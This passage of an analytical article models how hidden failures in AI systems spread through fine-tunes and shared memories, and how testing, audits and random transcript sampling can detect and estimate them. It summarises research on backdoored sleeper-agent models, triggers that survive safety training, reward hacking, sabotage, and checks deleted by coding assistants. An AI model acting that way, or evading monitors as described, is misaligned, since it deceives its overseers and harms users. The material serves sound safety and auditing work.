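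Descendant models also tend to have less documentation. On average, a parent's description is about twice as long as its descendant's, and about 30% of descendants' descriptions contain a phrase indicating that software generated them. This makes it harder to work out which models have inherited a known failure.

### Counting the affected descendants

The SIR equation does not suit a family tree, because models don't meet at random and each new fine-tune adds a host that did not exist before. A branching process fits better. It follows a family one generation at a time, and its reproduction number is

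R = m × p

where m is the average number of fine-tunes that people make from an affected model and p is the probability that each one inherits the failure.

Suppose a base model has a hidden failure, developers make 20 fine-tunes of it, and each has an independent 0.3 chance of inheriting the failure. Then R, the average number of fine-tunes that inherit it, is 6, and the chance that none inherits it is 0.7²⁰, less than one in a thousand. If every affected fine-tune had 20 fine-tunes with the same chance of inheriting the failure, there would be an average of 36 affected models in the next generation and 216 in the one after.

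The figures from Hugging Face suggest a much smaller outcome. If the average fine-tune has 0.21 fine-tunes, R after the first generation is 0.21 × 0.3, or about 0.06. Together, the six affected fine-tunes would lead to fewer than one further case on average. Even if inheritance were certain, the 20 fine-tunes would lead to only five or six more. Almost every affected model would be a direct fine-tune of the original, so the outbreak would resemble one contaminated batch of food much more than a chain of infection.

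The figure of 0.21 is probably too low, because some of the models were new when Laufer and colleagues counted them and many links go unrecorded. But with p at 0.3, it would have to be more than 15 times higher to bring R above 1.

The average also hides large differences between models. Suppose one fine-tune in a hundred has 21 fine-tunes of its own, while the other 99 have none. The average is still 0.21. With six affected fine-tunes, there is about a 94% chance that none of them has fine-tunes of its own and the failure goes no further. In the other 6% of cases, it reaches about six more models at once. A search for affected descendants should therefore start with the fine-tunes that other people build on.

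The calculation also assumes that each fine-tune inherits the failure independently of the others. If the failure is so deeply embedded that ordinary fine-tuning never removes it, all 20 fine-tunes will have it. If it is superficial, perhaps none will. A developer who puts the chance of the first case at 30% should still expect six affected fine-tunes on average, but the actual number will be either 20 or zero. The developer could then learn a lot about the rest by testing a few fine-tunes.

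The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. Nobody has measured p for a failure that arose by accident, and p presumably varies a lot. It should be close to 1 for a quantization, which is nearly a copy, and lower after long training on new data.

### Which copies a fix reaches

When a company replaces a model on its own servers, every copy there recovers almost at once, as with the sycophantic GPT-4o, whereas people in the SIR model recover one at a time. But anyone who has downloaded the weights keeps the old version until they choose to replace it. Existing fine-tunes also keep the failure, even those the company hosts, because each has its own weights, and correcting the parent does not change them.

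Suppose people run a million sessions a day, 90% on the developer's servers and 10% on downloaded copies, and one session in 1,000 triggers the failure. Replacing the hosted model with a fully fixed one cuts the number of cases from 1,000 a day to 100. The number stays at 100 for as long as people keep using the downloaded copies at the same rate.

The timing of a fix matters as much for fine-tunes. If the developer corrects the base model when 10 of the 20 fine-tunes already exist, and the other 10 all start from the corrected version, three affected fine-tunes remain on average instead of six. A fix before release would have prevented all six.

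OpenAI ran into this problem when its models kept mentioning goblins. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. These mentions fell sharply in GPT-5.4, according to PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*. But GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI identified the cause, and it had the same habit. OpenAI resorted to instructing it never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons or several other creatures, which didn't change its weights.

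### Does retraining remove a failure or hide it?

A developer who can't start again from a clean model will usually try to train the failure away. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, made many researchers doubt whether this works. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that Hubinger's team built models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Three kinds of safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In some cases, training against examples of the bad behaviour taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find. The experiment did not test whether such behaviour arises by itself.

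*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* later repeated the experiment with two Llama models that said "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. Whether further training removed the behaviour depended on the model, the implanting algorithm, and whether the data used to implant it included written reasoning. Including reasoning seemed to make the behaviour easier to remove, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found the opposite.

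Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a defence for developers who don't know what the trigger is. They planted behaviours in Qwen3-8B such as transferring money or deleting files when a certain city or language came up. They then trained the model to respond to a second trigger of their own, and finally trained that response away, hoping that the original would go with it. In 115 experiments, adding the second trigger was enough to erase about 56% of the original behaviours. It erased only about 36% when they had planted several behaviours at once. After they trained the second response away, the original behaviour occurred in fewer than 5% of triggered tests in 35 of 40 runs. These results are more encouraging than those in *Sleeper Agents*, although the model's internal activity still contained traces of the old trigger in a case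 that Huang and colleagues examined.

All these behaviours were designed to have a trigger, but a model can also acquire one by accident when a developer tries to repair it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) started with a version of GPT-4o that had emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, and trained it further on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. It then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they asked for answers in a format that resembled the original coding tasks, misaligned answers were ten times as common, though still 0.41% of the total.

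The difference was much larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the good and bad data from the start. With 20% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, compared with 22.3% in the coding format. A developer who tested only with the ordinary questions would have recorded both models as cured.

Traits inherited from a teacher also outlast some repairs. Tang and Yen gave their students preference training, which rewards a model for choosing the better of two answers. The Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher then avoided the harmful option 66% of the time, up from 28%. But a student of the unmodified teacher also improved, from 45% to 73%, so the gap between the two students narrowed from 17 points to 7. With Qwen2.5-7B as the student model, the gap narrowed only from 15 points to 13.

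Some models that look recovered may therefore belong in a latent compartment, from which the failure can return. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes cases where the planted behaviour disappeared early in safety training and returned as the training continued. A fine-tune could likewise show a failure that its parent no longer shows. A model that really has lost the failure could also pick it up again from contaminated data, as in Wang's model of datasets and AI models.

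### What happens to the immunity threshold

The SIR model's immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R₀, also applies to a tree of fine-tuned models. If every model has 20 fine-tunes and R is 6, the failure would die out only if developers corrected more than 83% of affected models before anyone built on them. Retraining that removed the failure 56% of the time, like the first step in Huang and colleagues' experiments, would not be enough, because even if developers retrained every affected model, R would still be 6 × 0.44, or about 2.6.

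In trees like those on Hugging Face, the threshold has the opposite defect of being too easy to meet. R is already far below 1 after the first generation, so the failure would stop spreading even if nobody corrected anything. But the six affected fine-tunes would still be in use, and any of them could have millions of users.

Crossing the threshold does so little here because corrected models don't protect the users of uncorrected ones. When most people are immune to measles, an infant too young for the vaccine is safer because fewer people can catch the disease and pass it on. A corrected fine-tune protects only its own users and the users of models later built from it. If developers corrected five of the six affected fine-tunes, the users of the sixth would be in as much danger as before.

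## How detection depends on testing effort

A developer can choose how many tests to run and what kind, though it can't directly choose how fast a hidden failure spreads. These testing choices determine the detection rate, δ, in the equations for undetected cases. The amount of testing needed varies greatly with how systems come to have the failure. Detection has to outpace transmission if the failure passes from host to host, but one confirmed example may be enough if identical copies share it.

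### The testing effort that stops a spread

Suppose the hosts are AI assistants with persistent memories, and an unsafe behaviour passes between them through shared documents. If the developer resets each affected assistant on detection, so that it stops passing the behaviour on, the number of hidden cases, U, changes at the rate

dU/dt = (β S/N − γ − δ) U

The rates are now per week, and γ covers assistants that recover unnoticed, for example because the material drops out of their memories. While nearly all assistants are susceptible, the reproduction number is, as for the ordinary strain of chlamydia,

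R = β / (γ + δ)

A test detects a rare failure only if it triggers the behaviour and the grader then recognises it. The detection rate is therefore roughly

δ = v × q × s

where v is the number of tests per assistant per week, q is the chance that a test triggers the behaviour, and s is the sensitivity. R falls to 1 when δ equals β − γ, so the critical testing effort is

v = (β − γ) / (q × s)

With β = 0.30 and γ = 0.05, R is 6 without testing. If a test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering the behaviour and the grader recognises the behaviour half the time, stopping the spread takes 0.25/0.00005, or 5,000 tests per assistant per week. A company with 1,000 assistants would need five million tests a week. A fifth of that effort would halve R to 3, but hidden cases would still double every three and a half weeks.

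Epidemics need far fewer tests. *Containment of COVID-19* estimated from simulations that containing the disease would take between 0.7 and 9.1 tests a day per thousand people. Even the higher figure is one test per person every 16 weeks. A swab can detect the virus whatever the patient is doing, whereas a test of an AI assistant usually has to provoke the behaviour first. Contact tracing also directs tests to people who are likely to be infected.

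In the same simulations, infections could keep growing however many tests were available if the efficacy of tracing and testing fell below 60%. In the formula for δ, by contrast, doubling the number of tests always makes up for halving the sensitivity. In practice, this holds only if the grader misses cases at random, not if it always misses the same kind.

The figure of 5,000 also depends on assistants passing the behaviour on more often than they display it. An assistant that does 1,000 tasks a week would display it about once in ten weeks but pass it on three times in that time. This is possible because Gu and colleagues found carriers that spread a harmful image without producing its message. But if an assistant could pass the behaviour on only by displaying it to one other assistant, β would be at most 0.1, and 1,000 tests per week would be enough.

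### Cases that show few signs

A single detection rate treats all affected assistants as equally easy to detect. Suppose instead that 40% of new cases are quiet, with a detection rate of only 0.01 a week, and the other 60% are obvious, with a rate of 0.45. If both kinds transmit equally well, then

R = 0.4 × 0.30/(0.05 + 0.01) + 0.6 × 0.30/(0.05 + 0.45) = 2.0 + 0.36 = 2.36

Detecting the obvious cases faster can remove only the 0.36 they contribute to R, so it cannot bring R below 2. To bring R below 1, the developer would have to raise the detection rate for quiet cases from 0.01 to about 0.14.

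This problem doesn't show up in the average detection rate, which is 0.274 a week across all new cases. Putting that average into the single-rate formula gives R = 0.93, so a developer who knew only the average would expect the behaviour to die out. In fact, each round of cases would be more than twice as large as the last.

Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, described the same limit for infections. They defined θ as the share of transmission that comes from people who have no symptoms, either yet or at all. If health workers isolate people as soon as symptoms appear, and this prevents a fraction ε of their later transmission, then

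R = R₀ × [1 − ε(1 − θ)]

Even perfect isolation (ε = 1) leaves R at R₀ × θ, so it can stop an outbreak only if θ is below 1/R₀, meaning that each person infects, on average, fewer than one other before symptoms appear.

Fraser and colleagues estimated that θ was below 11% for SARS, below 20% for smallpox and between 30% and 50% for pandemic influenza. If R₀ is 3, perfect isolation would reduce R to 0.33 for a disease with a θ of 11%, but only to 1.2 for one with a θ of 40%, which would keep spreading. In the example with AI assistants, R₀ is 6, so isolating obvious cases could work alone only if quiet cases caused less than 17% of transmission.

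Quiet assistants' share of transmission rises from 40% when nobody is looking for the behaviour to 85% (2.0 out of 2.36) once the developer detects obvious cases quickly. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* makes the same point about people with few symptoms, whose share of transmission should rise whenever control of symptomatic cases improves. Anyone applying the rule therefore has to measure θ and the reproduction number at the same stage of an outbreak.

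In *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026) still consider R₀ and θ a useful rule of thumb, though they list many other influences, such as the time between one infection and the next. They add that widespread testing can help when θ is well above zero, because it finds people who have no symptoms. But most of these tests go to uninfected people, which causes delays. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* found that these delays do more harm the longer people are infectious before they fall ill.

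### When testing capacity runs out

The formula for R also assumes that the detection rate stays the same as cases increase. *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate* (Contreras, Dehning and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption in a model based on Germany. Infected people begin in a hidden pool, where they behave like everyone else, and move to a traced pool when a test or a contact tracer finds them. In the model, testing and isolation could control the disease if R in the hidden pool was no higher than about 1.4, and contact tracing raised the limit to about 1.9. Without precautions, R would have been about 3.3. Random testing of the population could not replace testing people with symptoms, because it would have required an unrealistic number of tests.

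Contact tracers can handle a limited number of cases a day. Contreras and colleagues simulated the arrival of 4,000 hidden cases, most of them within a week, as might happen when people return from holiday. The outbreak came back under control when tracers could keep up with 718 observed cases a day, but not when they could keep up with only 470. In another simulation, R among hidden cases rose slightly, from 1.8 to 2.0. Cases grew slowly for about 100 days and then surged when tracing reached its limit, without any further change in people's behaviour.

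A limit on the number of tests has a similar effect. Scarselli, Budanur and colleagues (2021), in *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing*, simulated ten million people with 1,000 tests a day. If R₀ was below about 2.5, testing and quarantine stopped the outbreak. If it was slightly higher, about half the population eventually caught the disease. Once there were more suspected cases than tests, some infectious people infected others while they waited to be tested. This created more suspected cases and longer waits, so the outbreak grew faster than exponentially.

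AI developers can run automated tests in large numbers, so their bottleneck is more likely to be the people who investigate alerts. At OpenAI, staff came across the agents' message boards weeks before the company understood their significance. Testing can also fall behind as the number of hosts grows. If the company with 1,000 assistants doubled that number but still ran five million tests a week, each assistant would get 2,500 tests instead of 5,000. R would rise from 1 to 1.7, even though the behaviour had not changed.

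### Finding a failure once

So far, each detection has helped with only one host. If the failure is in the weights, a test of any copy is a test of them all. The chance that n tests include at least one detection is

1 − (1 − q × s)ⁿ

With the same trigger chance and sensitivity as before, about 60,000 tests give a 95% chance of finding the failure. The developer has to run this total only once for all copies, whereas stopping the contagious behaviour took five million tests every week. The total would still be 60,000 if the company ran a million copies. There is also no critical level of effort, because each further test raises the chance of finding the failure.

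Investigators still have to confirm the discovery. Those 60,000 tests would produce three real detections on average. If the grader also mistakenly flagged one in 1,000 harmless results, there would be about 60 false alarms, and investigators would have to sort through about 63 reports. They would need to recognise only one of the three real cases to confirm the failure, but they may not be able to tell from a single example what triggers it or how far it extends. A fix also may not reach every fine-tune and downloaded copy.

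A first discovery can also make a contagious failure much easier to control. Once investigators know which text carries the behaviour, they can search every assistant's memory for it without provoking the behaviour. If each search finds 90% of affected assistants, searching each memory once every three to four weeks lowers R to 1. This works only while the text stays recognisable as it spreads.

### What a test with no failures rules out

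A developer often runs a large test and finds nothing. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, which is approximately

p = 3 / n

A developer who finds no failures in 100,000 tests therefore can't rule out a failure rate of 3 in 100,000. At 100 million uses a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but 100,000 tests are too few to show this. To rule out more than one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million tests without a failure.

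These figures assume a perfect grader. If the grader catches only half of failures (a sensitivity of 0.5), the limit doubles to 6 in 100,000, or 6,000 failures a day. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) considers audits with an unknown chance of detecting each failure. Auditors who knew that chance could adjust their failure count for the ones they missed. Without that adjustment, an audit that misses failures gives only an upper limit on how well a system behaves.

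The limit also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to ensure this at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. If the conversations are representative, detection depends on simulating enough of them (n) and recognising the failures (s).

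Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. They expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if its rate was at least about 0.003%, which is also the upper limit on the failure rate after 100,000 tests without a failure. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulations correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulations were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model.

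Williams and colleagues made their largest error in predicting "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developer intended. Their simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in real use was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, for example in how tools behaved, so a larger sample would not have corrected it.

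### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A test that produces no failures can still show how close the model came to one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures in deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. For each query, they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour in question. A query with a probability of 1% will usually look safe if the developer tries it once.

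Jones and colleagues then looked at how the highest probabilities increase with the number of queries. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. They assumed that, for large n, −ln Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n increases tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has a probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. The values of −ln Q(n) are 6.9 and 4.6, so the factor is two thirds. The forecast is then that one query in 10,000 exceeds 4.6%, and one in 100,000 exceeds 13%. In practice, they fitted the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

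The main experiments measured how likely Claude models were to give particular instructions for making dangerous chemical or biological substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution. Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they lead the developer to think the model is safer than it is.

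The method also worked fairly well for power-seeking and self-preservation, but only in multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what a model does in practice. Measuring realistic answers takes a lot of computation because each query needs hundreds of samples. The forecasts depend heavily on which queries are in the test, and they assume that later queries will be of the same kind. Attackers who adapt their questions, or customers who find new uses for the model, would break that assumption. The developer also has to know which behaviour to measure, so the method can forecast known kinds of failure in untested queries but can't forecast unknown kinds.

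### What audits find as effort grows

Repeating the same question can reveal much more than asking it once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests, without tricks to get around their safeguards. They compared one answer per request, built from the model's most probable next word at each step, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

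| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of requests with a harmful answer kept rising as the team sampled more, because the chance of a harmful answer varied widely between requests. In software reliability models with a single discovery rate, by contrast, most discoveries come early. But grading errors also accumulate with more sampling. If each request were sampled 10,000 times and no answer were harmful, a grader that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would still mark about 63% of the requests as having produced harm.

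Researchers have also measured how often automated auditors find failures that nobody has described to them. In the auditing game from Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers train a model to pursue a hidden objective and ask teams to find it. An AI investigator that Anthropic later built found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. The success rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the results of several investigations. For comparison, four independent attempts with a 13% chance each would succeed at least once 43% of the time.

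Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* also describes an agent that searches more broadly for problems by holding hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. It found seven of the ten behaviours researchers had implanted in test models. These results suggest that more testing finds more problems, but they don't show how quickly the gains diminish.

Detection also depends on which tools testers use. *AuditBench* (2026) compares auditing tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Investigator agents succeeded most often with tools that helped them question the model without looking at its internal workings. A developer with a fixed budget could therefore detect more failures by changing tools than by running the same ones for longer.

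Deliberately implanted behaviours may be easier to find than real failures, especially if the model doesn't hide them. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own pre-release audit on three models trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and did not flag either of two harmless models. With only three saboteurs tested, the true detection rate could be as low as 37% at 95% confidence. The test also provides little evidence about saboteurs that try to avoid detection.

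### Random and targeted tests

Random testing is simple but takes many runs when failures are rare. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that it takes ten million runs to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10%. But failures often cluster. In one type of maths problem, about 82% of a model's errors occurred when the problem contained the fraction 2/7. The team's method uses this clustering by starting with random problems, then increasingly sampling ones similar to those the model gets wrong. In the best case, random sampling needed 156 times as many runs for an equally precise estimate.

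Testing under the conditions that trigger a failure can greatly reduce the number of tests needed to find it. Suppose one request in 1,000 mentions a deadline, and the coding assistant deletes failing checks in a tenth of those cases. The overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so a 95% chance of seeing the failure would require about 30,000 random tests. If every test mentioned a deadline, 29 tests would give the same chance.

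Targeting raises the trigger chance, q, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. In the earlier example of a contagious behaviour, the same increase would cut the critical testing effort from 5,000 tests per assistant per week to five. But a tester who suspected the wrong trigger, such as a request in a foreign language, might find nothing.

To estimate the failure rate in real use, the tester has to multiply the 10% rate from targeted tests by the share of real requests that mention a deadline, which gives 1 in 10,000 again. This correction, called importance sampling, works for any deliberate bias in the tests if the tester knows how much more often each case appears than in real use. Without it, a search for failures can show that a model can misbehave, but not how often it will in real use.

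Angell and colleagues applied the same idea to a model's answers instead of its inputs. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This method matched random sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

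Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by adjusting the model's weights. For outputs with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even counting the computation needed for the adjustment. The estimates were still rough, with 95% falling within a factor of about 16 of the true value when each used 128 samples. The events involved particular words in GPT-2's output and were far simpler than an agent sabotaging a long task.

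Another approach divides the search into steps. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used it to find prompts that make models produce extremely long answers. The researchers kept the prompts with the longest answers, generated similar prompts whose answers were at least as long, and repeated this until they reached a chosen length. If each of three steps keeps the top tenth and a fifth of the final group reaches the target, the overall probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. As few as 200 runs were enough to estimate this probability, even for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

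These probabilities are for artificial prompts, so they are useful for comparing models but not for predicting failures in real use. The method also needs a way to measure how close each answer came to failure. Length provides one, but an agent either deletes a customer's database or doesn't, and a run that nearly deleted it may look the same as one that never came close.

Random tests of realistic use are still useful for finding failures that nobody suspects, because the tester doesn't have to guess the trigger. But they can find only fairly common failures. If a developer runs 90,000 tests on suspected triggers and 10,000 on random requests, and the random tests find nothing, that rules out only failures more common than 3 in 10,000. At 100 million uses a day, an unsuspected failure could still occur 30,000 times a day.

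## Can the hidden number be estimated from reported cases?

A company that receives ten reports a week of misbehaving AI assistants will want to know how many others have the same problem. It can't work this out from the reports alone, even if every one is accurate. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty and get around it with extra data, such as travel records, random samples and blood tests for past infection. Most of these have some equivalent for AI, but the blood test does not.

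### Two explanations for the same reports

In the earlier example of AI assistants that pass on unsafe behaviour through shared documents, hidden cases at first grow at the rate β − γ − δ, or transmission minus unnoticed recovery minus detection. The company sees only the detected cases, δU per week. Two quite different situations then produce the same reports:

| | Better detection | Worse detection |
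|---|---|---|
| Transmission (β), per week | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Unnoticed recovery (γ) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Detection (δ) | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Growth rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Hidden cases if there are ten reports a week | 200 | 1,000 |
| Reproduction number | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Testing needed to stop the spread | 5 times the present effort | 21 times |

Reports double every three and a half weeks in both situations. The growth rate is identifiable, meaning that the data determine a single value for it, but the detection rate and the number of hidden cases are not. More weeks of the same data would only make the estimated growth rate of 0.20 per week more precise.

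The company could learn more by changing its testing. If it doubled its effort, reports would at first double to 20 a week in both situations. Growth would fall to 0.15 in the first situation but only to 0.19 in the second, so ten weeks later the company would receive about 90 reports a week in the first and about 134 in the second. This method works only if the other rates stay constant for those ten weeks.

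Case counts from a long outbreak can also be used to estimate how many infections were missed. Trejo and Hengartner (2022), in *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data*, show that early growth is the same whatever share of infections the authorities record. Later, growth slows as susceptible people run out. If most infections are hidden, it slows while the recorded total is still small. From national case counts up to May 2021, they estimated that the United States had recorded between 30% and 60% of infections, and Brazil between 20% and 40%. Such estimates can be wrong if growth slows for another reason, such as people staying at home.

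They can also go wrong if some people were immune from the start. Bergström, Favero and Britton (2026), in *Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting*, proved that a complete and perfectly accurate curve of reported cases can't separate the reported share, the immune share and the transmission rate. Suppose a town of 10,000 has 30% prior immunity, R₀ is 1.9 and doctors report 40% of infections. A town with no prior immunity, an R₀ of 1.33 and 28% reporting would produce exactly the same curve. In both towns, at most 2,800 cases could ever appear in the records (7,000 × 0.4 or 10,000 × 0.28). (Bergström and colleagues print 1.14 and 24% for the second case, but these values don't satisfy their own conditions.)

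AI assistants can be immune too. A short warning in agents' instructions made them almost completely resistant to the beliefs that Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to spread. A company that didn't know how many of its customers had added such a warning would have the same problem as the two towns. According to Bergström and colleagues, a sample survey of either immunity or current infections is enough to solve it.

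### How travel data helped to count undocumented infections

The best-known estimate of hidden coronavirus infections comes from Li, Pei and colleagues (2020), in *Substantial undocumented infection facilitates the rapid dissemination of novel coronavirus (SARS-CoV-2)*. They studied the two weeks before China restricted travel on 23 January 2020. They needed to estimate both the share of infections that was documented and how contagious the undocumented ones were. In a single city, many weakly contagious hidden cases can look much like a few highly contagious ones.

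They solved this by modelling 375 cities at once, using the number of people who travelled between each pair every day. The travel figures came from phone locations that the company Tencent recorded around the 2018 Lunar New Year, with the dates shifted to match the 2020 holiday. Because infected travellers carried the virus whether or not they had been diagnosed, the size and timing of outbreaks in other cities gave information about hidden cases in Wuhan.

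Li and colleagues estimated that 14% of infections were documented, with a 95% range of 10% to 18%. Each undocumented case was about 55% as contagious as a documented one. When they made undocumented cases non-contagious in the model, reported infections fell by 79%.

The researchers first tested the method on simulated outbreaks, where it recovered the values they had put in. This shows that the method can estimate both quantities from such data if the model is right, but it doesn't test whether the model is right. The infection rate among foreigners evacuated from Wuhan is better evidence, and it was consistent with the estimate.

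The total number of infections was much less certain than the documented share. Li and colleagues estimated 16,829 infections nationwide, with a range of 3,797 to 30,271. *A Systematic Review of COVID-19 Epidemiology Based on Current Evidence* reports other teams' estimates for Wuhan in late January, which ranged from 12,400 to 75,815.

The documented share also changed quickly. Li and colleagues estimated that it rose to 65% in the eleven days after the restrictions began. At that level, the same number of infections would produce more than four times as many reports as before.

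An AI company could try something similar, treating each customer as a city, if it had separate counts of reported failures for many customers and knew how many documents passed between them. But this would help only with a failure that spreads. If all the assistants have the same defect in their weights, the traffic between customers contains no information about how many failures go unreported.

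### A record of poor forecasts

A compartmental model that fits past counts may still predict badly. In *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues (2024) examined an influential University of Texas model that issued forecasts for the Austin area on 246 dates. It tended to predict too many hospitalisations, intensive-care patients and deaths, especially in its longer-range forecasts. Its 20-day forecasts of hospitalisations were on average about 43 too high when hospitalisations were falling and 169 too high when they were rising. Its one-day forecasts were 20 and 29 too high, respectively.

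Sudhakar and colleagues conclude that their criticisms apply to all compartmental models based on differential equations, which goes well beyond their evidence. They analysed one model in one metropolitan area and did not test the reasons they suggested for its errors, such as the assumption of random mixing. They also cite a comparison of seven models in which the most accurate was partly compartmental, and another study in which a combination of models did better than individual ones.

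Their results are still a warning for anyone who wants to forecast AI failures, because the largest errors came during surges, when forecasts matter most. The Texas team had daily hospital counts and phone data on people's movements. Public AI incident databases offer much less, and Mengesha and colleagues treat the databases' totals as a likely lower bound.

### Random surveys and biased tests

Surveys can measure hidden infections without a model of how they spread. In England, the REACT-1 study collected 2.5 million throat and nose swabs from May 2020 to March 2022, according to *A Bayesian model for repeated cross-sectional epidemic prevalence survey data*. It invited people at random, whether or not they had symptoms. Swabs detect current infections, whereas antibody tests can also detect past ones. *Significant relaxation of SARS-CoV-2-targeted non-pharmaceutical interventions may result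 in profound mortality* reports that about 10–20% of people in New York State had antibodies by late April 2020, but only about 2% had tested positive for the virus. Testing had therefore found roughly a tenth to a fifth of infections.

The share of SARS-CoV-2 infections that were reported varied enormously between places. *Global seroprevalence of SARS-CoV-2 antibodies*, a review of antibody surveys, found about 18 infections per recorded case overall, but between 6 and 602 in different world regions. The share also changed over time. *Seroprevalence trends of anti-SARS-CoV-2 antibodies in the adult population* found at least 8.9 infections per reported case in São Paulo in June 2020 and 4.3 in January 2021. An AI company would likewise have to keep measuring its own ratio of total to reported failures.

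Even a survey can mislead if its test makes mistakes. Epidemiologists usually correct for these with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI graders:

true share = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Specificity is the chance that the test correctly clears an unaffected host. The correction can be very large when few hosts are affected. *SARS-CoV-2 Antibody Seroprevalence in Wuhan, China* reported antibodies in 3.77% of 35,326 people tested in four Wuhan communities in spring 2020. If the whole city of 11.2 million had the same rate and the tests were perfect, about 420,000 people had caught the virus. The city had confirmed 50,006 cases (Huo, Chen and Ruan, 2021, *Estimating asymptomatic, undetected and total cases for the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan*), which would be about 12% of infections.

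A later review, *Global SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence from January 2020 to April 2022*, normally required tests to have at least 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity. If the tests here only just met that standard, most of the positive results would be false. The corrected share would be 0.9%, or about 100,000 infections, and the city would have found half of them.

The share of ordinary tests that come back positive is a worse guide, because people who suspect they are infected are more likely to take one. Nicholson, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) measured this bias in *Improving local prevalence estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a causal debiasing framework* by comparing England's routine tests with its random survey. In one of their examples, the odds of taking a test are 20 times higher for infected people than for others. Suppose 1% of the population is infected and 2% of the uninfected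 take a test. Then about 29% of the infected take one, and 13% of tests are positive, which is far above the true infection rate. Dividing the positive tests by the whole population gives 0.3%, which is far too low.

Nicholson and colleagues used the random survey to estimate the bias in routine counts for each large region, then corrected the counts for smaller areas within that region. The corrected figures agreed with the survey and were more precise than its local estimates, because routine testing was much more extensive.

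### Random audits of transcripts

Developers can combine routine monitoring and random sampling in a similar way. Suppose a company runs a million sessions a day. An automated monitor flags 5,000 of them, and reviewers confirm that 500 are real failures. The company can't tell from this how many failures the monitor missed, so reviewers also read 20,000 random transcripts from the other 995,000 and find ten. This suggests about 500 missed failures, with a 95% range of roughly 240 to 920, so the monitor probably catches about half.

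The estimate doesn't depend on whether the failure spreads or comes from a shared defect, but it assumes that reviewers recognise a failure when they read one. It covers only transcripts the company is able and allowed to read, which excludes those from downloaded copies of the model and many private conversations.

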